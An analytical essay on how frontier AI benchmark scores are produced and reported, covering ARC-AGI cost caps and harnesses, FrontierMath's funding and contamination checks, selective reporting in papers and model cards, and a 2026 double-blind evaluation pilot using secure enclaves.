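ARC Prize's policy limits each run on the semi-private set to $10,000. Its June test of Opus 4.8 exceeded that limit, and ARC Prize said it would set a maximum cost for each game. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, reports twelve semi-private runs that cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. The two headline results cost about $19,000 and $26,000. After those runs, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still had a note saying it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

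ARC Prize did not explain the exception in its account of the Astra tests. It may treat the cap as a default it can waive, or OpenAI may have contributed computing credits, which the policy allows if ARC Prize discloses them. In December 2024, the cap determined only which scores could be ranked. ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model twice on the semi-private tasks, using 172 times as much computing in one run as in the other. It published both scores, 87.5% for the larger run and 75.7% for the smaller, but ranked only the cheaper, smaller run.

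Even that decision depended on an assumed price, because OpenAI was not yet selling o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) now puts the cost of the cheaper run at $2,680, based on the later price of a related model. The ARC-AGI-2 paper estimated the same run at $200 a task, or $20,000 for the 100 tasks, which would have been twice the cap.

At list prices, the twelve Astra runs cost about $358,500 in total. Testing each of the 19 missing models once at the $10,000 limit would cost at most $190,000. Someone else may have paid for the Astra runs, so ARC Prize may not have been able to afford both, but the comparison suggests that the gaps reflect the organisers' priorities and limited time as well as their budget.

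### Two harnesses for one model

A model playing an ARC-AGI-3 game has to remember what it has learned over hundreds of moves, so the harness strongly affects the score. ARC Prize at first gave every model the same minimal harness because it wanted to measure the model, not the engineering around it. When engineers build a harness by hand, the score is partly due to their work. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness on a game known in advance.

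In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the minimal harness was holding its models back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. OpenAI switched on two features that its own products use. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

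Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

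The Decoder's article compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI measured Sol's score on the public games and ARC Prize measured Opus 5's on the semi-private ones. Sol's official semi-private score was 7.8%. If the new settings had raised it in the same proportion as on the public games, it would have reached about 22%, below Opus 5's score. This rough estimate shows that the order of the two models was still uncertain.

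By September, ARC Prize was running two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also uses the model provider's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long records. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
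|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Oddly, "none" scored twice as high as "low" with the standard harness, but each setting was run only once, so this could be chance or a real effect. The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six scores, which matters little for the adapter because its six scores are within about 3 points of each other.

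Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize has not published a semi-private score for Sol with the adapter, so the gap between the two models at their best is unknown. Sol's 38.3% on the public games suggests that the gap is well under the 92 points in the press comparison.

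ARC Prize promised to label the harness for each result on its leaderboard, but its results page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, so GPT-6's 99.95% is in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed the adapter to score 100%.

Even scores from the standard harness are not all comparable. In June 2026, ARC Prize changed the instructions for each game because models from OpenAI and Google had been returning moves without writing down any reasoning. Retesting the six models already scored would have cost about $40,000, so ARC Prize left their old scores in place.

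### Earlier scores and possible leakage

ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 in December 2024, and it scored 75.7% and 87.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks, which the rules allow. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the released version was a different model from the preview. The released version scored 53% at medium reasoning effort. ARC Prize added a notice to its original report.

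The gaps between public and semi-private scores have been harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives both scores for five systems in 2024. Claude 3.5 scored 21% on the public tasks and 14% on the semi-private ones, and GPT-4o scored 9% and 5%. An entry by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which used GPT-4o to write and select programs, scored 42% and 43%. ARC Prize suggested four possible causes of the gaps: small test sets, contamination, overfitting to the public examples, and easier public tasks. Greenblatt's result is slight evidence against the last explanation, but one system is not enough to rule it out.

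The organisers also worried about the private set, because every contest from 2020 to 2024 had used the same 100 tasks and entrants had received an estimated 10,000 scores on them. The ARC-AGI-2 paper calls this a substantial risk. But an ARC answer is a whole grid, so the majority vote that works on yes/no tests would gain very little here.

The semi-private set can be used to check for overfitting to the private set, because ARC Prize introduced it only in 2024 and the contest had not used it for feedback. The 2020 winner scored 20% on the private tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. The ARChitects, the leading prize-winning team of 2024, scored 53.5% and 56%. With 100 tasks in each set, both differences are well within chance. Two entries cannot rule out overfitting, but they show no sign that the 10,000 scores had caused much of it.

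The contest has since grown. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in one year. Faisal reports that the best team scored 91.25% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026, up from 24.03% the year before.

Keeping a test set secret also doesn't prevent a company from training on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzles called Witness, found that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having trained on games of the same type, although the results cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that Opus 5 may still have improved at reasoning in general.

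### FrontierMath and its funder

Unlike with ARC-AGI, an AI company owns most of the FrontierMath questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and has the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch can test any model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

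The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them. It explained the terms of ownership and access only after critics complained.

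OpenAI's access matters because OpenAI announced that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, far above any earlier model. In the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu of Epoch said that there was a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

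When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it on FrontierMath and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing, or the gap may come from the questions, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290.

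The change of questions cannot be the whole explanation if the later set includes all the earlier problems. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, which would be 15.5% of the 290 even if o3 had failed the other 110. ARC Prize's tests showed that the model had changed too. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, but the public remembered the higher one.

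None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. A better test is to compare a model's scores on problems that OpenAI has with its scores on problems it does not have. Epoch published such a comparison for GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, a separate set of especially hard problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI did not have. It therefore solved 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the others, the opposite of what contamination would cause, but with so few problems solved, the difference could be chance.

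Each of the two runs solved six problems, but not the same six. A single run, which is all ARC Prize allows, would have given the same score but a misleading picture of which problems the model could solve.

### What secrecy cost FrontierMath

Epoch AI had published only 12 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems, so outsiders had little chance of finding faults in the other 338. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed. Such errors mostly lower the scores of strong models, because a correct answer can be marked wrong when the answer on file is wrong.

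Security also made some scores less precise. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, to keep the questions away from DeepSeek's own servers. Fireworks' servers failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large. For Grok 4, 8 of the 48 Tier 4 questions ran into connection errors, which Epoch generally counted as wrong answers. When Opus 4.8 timed out at its highest setting on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026, ARC Prize instead left out the score.

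The corrected benchmark has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* still states that OpenAI funded the work and has "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark", and refers readers to a separate statement for details.

The leading models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. A single run can score 98%, after rounding, only on a test of at least 40 problems. OpenAI had been given 28, so the score probably includes problems that Epoch withheld, which Astra could not have answered from leaked solutions. Access to the questions has not guaranteed OpenAI the lead. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%.

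Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so small corrections can change a score by several percentage points. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave Fable 5.1 a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. These figures correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41.

### Why the organisers ration their tests

Both organisers have good reasons to limit testing. ARC Prize, a small nonprofit, says it cannot test every model because of cost, staff time and the need to limit exposure of the hidden tasks. One run on ARC-AGI-3 can cost as much as a small research grant. Even a careful company could record the questions by accident, and every new company adds another possible source of leaks. A leaked set is expensive to replace because new tasks need human testing, which for ARC-AGI-2 involved more than 400 people.

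These reasons justify testing fewer models, but they do not explain every choice. The risk of leakage is a good reason to refuse Fable 5 under a 30-day retention rule, at least until organisers can test models without showing the questions to their developers. But it does not justify rejecting an outside entry that ARC Prize has already run on the semi-private tasks, because the foundation has already paid for the run and taken the risk. Publishing both scores would give readers more information than publishing neither. Listing the reason for each missing score would take almost no effort.

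ARC-AGI and FrontierMath are unusual benchmarks, so other organisers may behave differently. Companies announce these scores on launch day, which puts more pressure on the organisers than those of a specialist benchmark would face, and few benchmarks cost as much to run. Both organisers also publish more about their methods and mistakes than most do, and a less open one could have the same problems without anyone noticing. Even so, ARC Prize's record is incomplete. The 19 gaps on its results page cover only models that had passed at least one of its admission tests, and it publishes no list of the models it turned down altogether.

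## What papers and model cards report

Even when organisers are willing to score a model, its developer usually decides whether readers see the result. Most people see benchmark scores in research papers and launch announcements. When an official test is slow, expensive or limited to a few attempts, researchers and developers can report a score on the public questions, send only their best candidates for official scoring, or average over the parts of the benchmark that are easiest to run. Readers can still make some comparisons from these scores, but which ones depends on how the scores were produced.

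### Public questions in place of the official test

MathVista and MMMU are 2023 benchmarks that test whether models can reason about pictures. Each has public answers for a small portion of its questions and withheld answers for the rest. MathVista has 6,141 questions on mathematics with figures, 1,000 of which have public answers. MMMU covers college subjects, with a public validation set of 900 questions and an official test set of 10,500. Developers can score a model on the public portions themselves, so they usually report those scores.

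Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, gave a headline MMMU score of 62.4%, more than 5 points above the previous best. That score came from the 900 validation questions, with a majority vote over 32 attempts at each. With one attempt per question, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 56.8%. The 2.6-point lead is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, treating the two scores as independent. On the 10,500 official test questions, the same lead would have been almost four standard errors. On MathVista's public portion, Gemini Ultra led GPT-4V by 3.1 points (53.0% to 49.9%), or about 1.4 standard errors. Using the public portion made these comparisons less precise, whether or not its questions were contaminated.

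A public portion can still rank models correctly while it is new. *NitiBench+* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,670 questions on Thai law, split into a published validation set, a hidden test set and a reserve. The 13 models evaluated ranked in almost the same order on the validation and test sets, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. They had little chance to train on the validation questions, which were only then being published. The developers plan to compare each new model's scores on the two sets and treat a validation score far above the test score as a sign that the model has seen the validation set.

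Scores on the same public portion of a benchmark are comparable if the models have had similar exposure to it, which is hard to know once the questions have been online for a few years. A public score from one paper is not comparable with an official score from another, and if a paper names the test only as "MMMU", readers cannot tell which kind of score it is reporting.

### Sending only the best candidates

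Teams in contests usually choose a few models by their development-set scores and submit only those for official scoring. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) describes this as common in publications and contests, and argues that it cannot show which method is better. Two versions of one method may tie on the development set and then get very different official scores, so chance decides which of them represents the method. The paper recommends submitting several versions trained from different random starting points, comparing the distributions of their scores, and using a development set about as large as the test set.

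Some contest papers disclose enough to show how well a team chose what to submit. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* describes a team that compared candidate ensembles (combinations of models that vote on each answer) on a development set and made at least three submissions to the hidden test. The ensemble with the best development score did worst on the test, at 0.5339. The team had an earlier warning of this when it split its 504 development examples in half, and the best candidate on one half lost 0.267 on the other in one subtask. Loosening a voting rule raised another development score from 0.7151 to 0.7322 but lowered the official score from 0.6512 to 0.6483. Each official score is a single observation, so these results show only that the development set was too small to guide the choice.

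*Deep Neural Baselines for Computational Paralinguistics* (2019) describes trying various settings for a speech-analysis contest and using three of the five allowed submissions. The official scores, measured as a correlation, were 0.28, 0.302 and 0.335, all below the organisers' baseline of 0.343. If the paper had reported only the 0.335, readers would have thought the method more dependable than it was.

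*SATLab at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022) describes two submissions. The first scored best in cross-validation, which tests a model on successive slices of the training data. The second scored nearly as well but made a more even mix of errors. The first did better on one task and the second on the other. The official scores were only 0.03 and 0.008 below the cross-validation scores, so selection bias was probably small here.

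When a team uses development data to choose which model to submit, the official score is a fair measure of that model, as the calculations on choosing candidates showed. Readers can use such scores to decide which model to use, but to compare the methods behind the models they also need to know how many candidates each team tried.

### Complete records

A few entrants publish every score they received. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) lists the public and private scores of each scored submission to a knee-scan contest with 6,299 teams. The team's first entry scored 0.735 in public and 0.713 in private. Later entries had public scores of up to 0.957 and private scores about 0.015 lower. The first entry had the largest drop, before the team had any feedback to adapt to, so the drop probably reflects harder private cases rather than adaptive overfitting.

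The list also shows that the team's own model had a public score of 0.887, while the scores above 0.95 came from ensembles published by other people. Mixing the team's models into one of those ensembles changed its private score by 0.000 and −0.001. A paper that reported only the top score would have concealed this.

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) lists all 47 of the campaign's official validation submissions to a biology contest with 1,458 teams. The list is in order, gives the rank each score would have earned, and marks each new best, so readers can see how many tries each improvement took.

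Such lists depend on researchers being honest after the fact. *FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting which adverts people click, describes a way for researchers to commit to what they will report before testing. They record every model they will report, with a digital fingerprint of its file, the comparison they will make, and how they will interpret a result in the opposite direction. The software opens the test set only after this record is made, and it rejects any model whose validation score has changed. The paper acknowledges that the tool would not detect someone repeating the whole procedure in a different folder.

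Many leaderboards let entrants decide whether to publish their results. On MERA Multi, a Russian-language benchmark covering images, audio and video, an entrant sees its official score privately and decides whether to request publication, according to *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025). If it does, experts check the run's logs before the score appears. A model may therefore be missing from that leaderboard because its developer disliked its official score and did not request publication.

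### Results on a convenient subset

Authors can also leave out part of a benchmark. BEIR tests search systems on 18 datasets, from medical papers to tweets, to cover as many kinds of search as possible. Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues (2023) report in *Resources for Brewing BEIR* that many papers gave results on arbitrary subsets of 11 to 15 datasets.

Authors began printing their own tables because the organisers' spreadsheet of scores went out of date, not because of secrecy. Only the organisers could edit the spreadsheet, so researchers had to contact them to add a result, and the work became too much.

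The choice of datasets can change which system scores highest. Kamalloo and colleagues ran five systems on all 18 datasets, scoring them from 0 to 1 on how well they placed relevant documents in the first ten results. BM25, a traditional keyword method, averaged 0.429, and TAS-B, a neural network, averaged 0.424. Leaving out TREC-COVID, BioASQ and Touché-2020 puts TAS-B ahead by about 0.44 to 0.42, while leaving out NQ, FiQA and DBPedia instead widens BM25's lead to about 0.46 to 0.43. An author could omit datasets for practical reasons, since BioASQ alone requires searching nearly 15 million passages.

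Two papers' results can be compared on the datasets they share if both papers report a score for each dataset. Two papers that each cover 15 of a benchmark's 18 datasets share at least 12, but two that each cover 11 may share only four. Averages over different subsets are not comparable.

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues opened an official leaderboard that accepts one submission a day. It scores all entrants the same way, but they may keep their results private.

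### Three companies' launch reports

Companies launching a model make these choices for dozens of benchmarks at once. The table covers OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, and Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro. R&D World (2026) compiled the Claude figures, and *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025) transcribes Google's card.

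| Model | Benchmark and score | Type of score | Questions | Stated about runs or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, 99.9% | Official (ARC Prize) | Semi-private | Highest at any effort setting; harness with OpenAI's own features |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6% | Not stated | Hidden | Highest at any effort setting |
| GPT-6 Astra | Intelligence Index v4.1.1, 61.2 | Official (Artificial Analysis) | Mostly public | Highest at any effort setting |
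| GPT-6 Astra | GPQA Diamond, 96.0% | Self-reported | Public | Highest at any effort setting |
| GPT-6 Astra | DeepSWE v1.1, 74.1% | Self-reported | Public | Highest at any effort setting |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 84.3% | Self-reported | Public | Opus 4.8 takes over when safeguards intervene |
| Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified, 85.0% | Self-reported | Public | Harness changes affect comparisons with other models |
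| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, 31.1% | Official ("ARC Prize Verified") | Semi-private | None beside the score |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPQA Diamond, 91.9% | Self-reported | Public | No tools |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam, 37.5% | Self-reported | Public | No tools |

Reporting the highest score across effort settings introduces some selection bias. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 96% has a standard error of 1.4 points. If six settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 1.8 points too high on average. Astra's lead over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on this test was 0.7 points.

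OpenAI's page rarely gives the number of runs, but readers can sometimes infer from a score that there was more than one. The page lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, which a single run cannot produce, since 187 correct answers make 94.4% and 188 make 94.9%. OpenAI probably averaged several runs. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 matches a single run with 40 of 41 problems correct.

Google DeepMind's February 2026 methods note, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, states that Gemini's scores count only the first attempt unless otherwise specified, and that the company averages several trials on small benchmarks. Google takes most competitors' scores from their own reports, so a table can compare Google's average with another company's score at its best setting. Google DeepMind's August 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, has a notes column beside the scores but describes the methods on a separate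 page. Anthropic's June launch page is harder to use because its comparison table appears to be an image, which readers can't search or copy text from.

Refusals make comparisons harder still, because Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable from answering some questions and each tester handles this differently. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5.1 refused. On ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym, it reported scores from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, under Fable's name. It left Fable out of three biology and chemistry tests because Fable refused most of the questions. OpenAI also ran Astra on ExploitBench without its production safeguards. Astra scored 100%, but the publicly released version refuses to write exploits.

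Anthropic used yet another method for AutomationBench, a test of office tasks. Its launch table for Fable 5.1 lists scores of 31.4% for the new model and 17.1% for Fable 5. Vellum, a software company, called this the biggest relative jump in the table but noted that Fable 5 scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened. Some of the jump may therefore come from fewer interventions rather than better office work.

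OpenAI's table matches Anthropic's on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but lists Fable 5 at 17.4% instead of 17.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 18.1% instead of 19.6%. The differences are small, but they reduce Sol's lead over Fable 5 from 2.5 points to 0.7.

Missing scores are more common. OpenAI's table has 40 rows, and the four rival models have scores in 71 of their 160 cells. Gemini 3.8 Flash has scores in only eight rows. No rival has a score in 13 rows, mostly because those tests measure safety, cybersecurity, biology or long documents and OpenAI designed several of them. Apart from the refusals, the page gives no reason for the gaps. The table shows Astra behind Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (57.2% to 65.0%) and on the Intelligence Index (61.2 to 65.7), so OpenAI did not simply leave out results where its model lost.

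Scores on that index also depend on the date. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 on version 5.0.1, about four points below its score on version 4.1.1, because the tests changed. Company pages change too. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives one date for each card, either its publication or its latest update, so a reader who cites a score needs to record the date they viewed it.

### How far papers lag behind the best models

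Academic authors also choose which models to test, and Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how old those models are in *Frontier Lag*, posted in May 2026 and revised in September. A language model screened 112,303 records in the OpenAlex database of research papers, dated from January 2022 to early April 2026, and picked out 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding.

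The study ranked models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, it measured the gap between the best model tested and the best model publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model tested was still GPT-3.5 or older, though most of those papers named only "ChatGPT", which the study counted as GPT-3.5.

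The estimated gap depends on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could examine stated this. For the rest, they assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if the tests took place on the publication date and falls to 3.83 if they took place a year before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, it was 3.52. There is a lag in every case, but the true gap may be well below the estimate of 10.45 points.

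Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap in 12,668 papers, just over two-thirds of their sample. The rest have no measurement, mainly because they could not match the paper's main model to a known model. They excluded 11 papers whose model had no index score rather than estimate one, and they left out papers that tested only unreleased models. They do not test whether cost, limited access or slow publication causes the lag, so the study is not evidence that restricted test sets contribute to it. Comparisons between models within one paper remain valid despite the lag, but conclusions about AI in general do not, and they estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw such conclusions.

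### A compilation of 34 frontier models

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compiled scores for 34 models that ten companies released between June 2024 and March 2026, and tested whether models that score higher on coding (SWE-bench Verified) also score higher on science questions (GPQA Diamond). The correlation was 0.72, and 0.65 in a core set of 23 models without unverified scores.

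Most of the scores are self-reported, which Amin acknowledges as a limitation. A model needed both a coding score and a science score to enter the analysis, but Amin does not say how many models lacked one. If companies withhold weak scores, the correlation between the two could be too high or too low. Amin adds other tests, but only nine of the models had a score on Humanity's Last Exam, and only four had one on IFEval, which tests instruction following. A model's coding score cannot replace a missing science score, because it predicts the science score only to within about 16 points either way.

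Copying scores from many reports also introduces errors. The compilation gives Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 84.8% on GPQA Diamond, but Meta announced 69.8% on GPQA Diamond. Both listed scores match those Anthropic published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a custom coding harness and many sampled answers to each science question. The row, which is in the core set, looks like a mistake.

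Claude 3.7 Sonnet's row lists 62.3% for coding and 68.0% for science, but the same model could appear 8 and 17 points better with a different set-up. Amin also lists GPT-5.4 at two effort settings, where it scored 84.2% and 92.0% on GPQA Diamond. Leads smaller than these differences mean little unless both companies used similar settings.

### What to state beside a score

A model's name alone does not identify which version was tested. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that companies change models under the same name and withdraw old versions. On one prime-number recognition test, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Michaelov and colleagues advise authors to report at least an approximate version and the date of the run, so that readers know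 when not to expect the same behaviour.

The table lists what a reader needs to compare a score with others.

| Item | Detail to give |
|---|---|
| Question set | Benchmark version, portion used, number of questions, and whether the answers were public |
| Candidates | Number of models or variants tried, and the data used to choose among them |
| Official runs | Number of official scorings, every score received, and whether the headline is a single run, an average or the highest |
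| Harness | Software, tools, effort setting, attempts per question, and treatment of refusals and failed runs |
| Date | Day of the test and exact model version |

The number of candidates is the hardest to determine, because developers may disagree about whether a small change makes a new candidate. A rough count is good enough, because even an error of a factor of two changes the correction only slightly. The highest of 20 equally good candidates scores on average 1.87 standard errors too high, and the highest of 40 scores 2.16 too high. Nobody outside the company can verify the count, but a company risks more by making a false statement than by saying nothing.

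The imaginary company with 20 candidates would then add one sentence to its published 81.2%: "We compared 20 candidates on 1,000 public questions and submitted three to the official test, run with the organisers' harness; one was refused, and the other two scored 80% and 81.2%." With the date and model version added, a reader could see that 81.2% was the higher of two official scores and that 18 candidates had no official score.

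## Pilots and proposals for testing without exposing the questions

Companies guard their models' weights, the learned numbers that define them, so organisers with secret questions nearly always send the questions to the company's servers and rely on its promise not to keep them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that research on outside testing had focused on the companies' security and often overlooked the evaluators' secrets. Several projects have since tried to protect both sides, or to make leaks matter less.

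### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the model weights.

Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the cloud computer it ran on. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that manages each side's uploads and approvals. The benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied prompts, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor, used them to run the test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts.

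The model ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, according to the project's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). Users can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software they expected.

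Two millionaires could use an enclave to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both would inspect a short program that compares two numbers and deletes them, check that the enclave is running that program, and send in their balances. A model test is harder because each side also has secret code, which the other would want to inspect. The solution is to let each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The full procedure has seven steps:

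1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and scoring code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party checks the enclave's signed fingerprint.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test.
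5. Each party uploads its code and secrets to the enclave.
6. Each party reviews the visible part of the other's code, along with a signed confirmation that the hidden part uses only approved functions, and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

In the general design, the evaluator receives only summary figures. In the pilot, however, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and had its staff grade them, so the two sides saw the following.

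| Item | What Google could see | What AVERI could see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything | Nothing |
| Code that runs the model | Everything | Only part of it |
| Prompts | Nothing | Everything |
| Model's answers | Nothing | Everything |
| Grades | A confidential report from AVERI | Everything |

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that checks whether chatbots give harmful answers. MLCommons has published 1,200 of its prompts for practice, and the full test has more than 24,000. The pilot used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, taken from a reserve that no model had ever processed. MLCommons keeps the reserve so that it can replace prompts over time. It could reuse the prompts on the next company's model after a test in an enclave, but not after sending them to a company's servers, because nobody could then be sure that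 they were still unseen.

The partners published no score for Gemini. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone graded its run and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The technical report does not give the number of prompts or the results of the Singapore test.

### What the pilot left unproved

The pilot did not fully meet its design. Gemini depends on some of Google's own functions, and replacing them all with open-source versions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that every hidden part used only approved functions, and it accepted the test with those limits. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified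 the proof of what was running.

The pilot's most serious weakness is probably that it ran on the cloud of Google, the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. Trask and colleagues argue that nobody can read an enclave's contents unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. AVERI therefore had better protection than a contract alone would give, but it still had to trust Google to some extent. Another company's cloud could have hosted the test. According to MINT Research's notes, an earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, ran on Microsoft's Azure. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that this trial used GPT-2 and public data, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential.

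The 2026 pilot shows that a large company will run a commercial model this way, and that the model works. It shows much less about cost. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, citing Nvidia's 2023 measurements. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that enclaves on ordinary processors with built-in matrix arithmetic can be more cost-efficient than those on Nvidia's H100 chips, which might help organisers with small models to test. But Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review, and they do not report how many hours these took.

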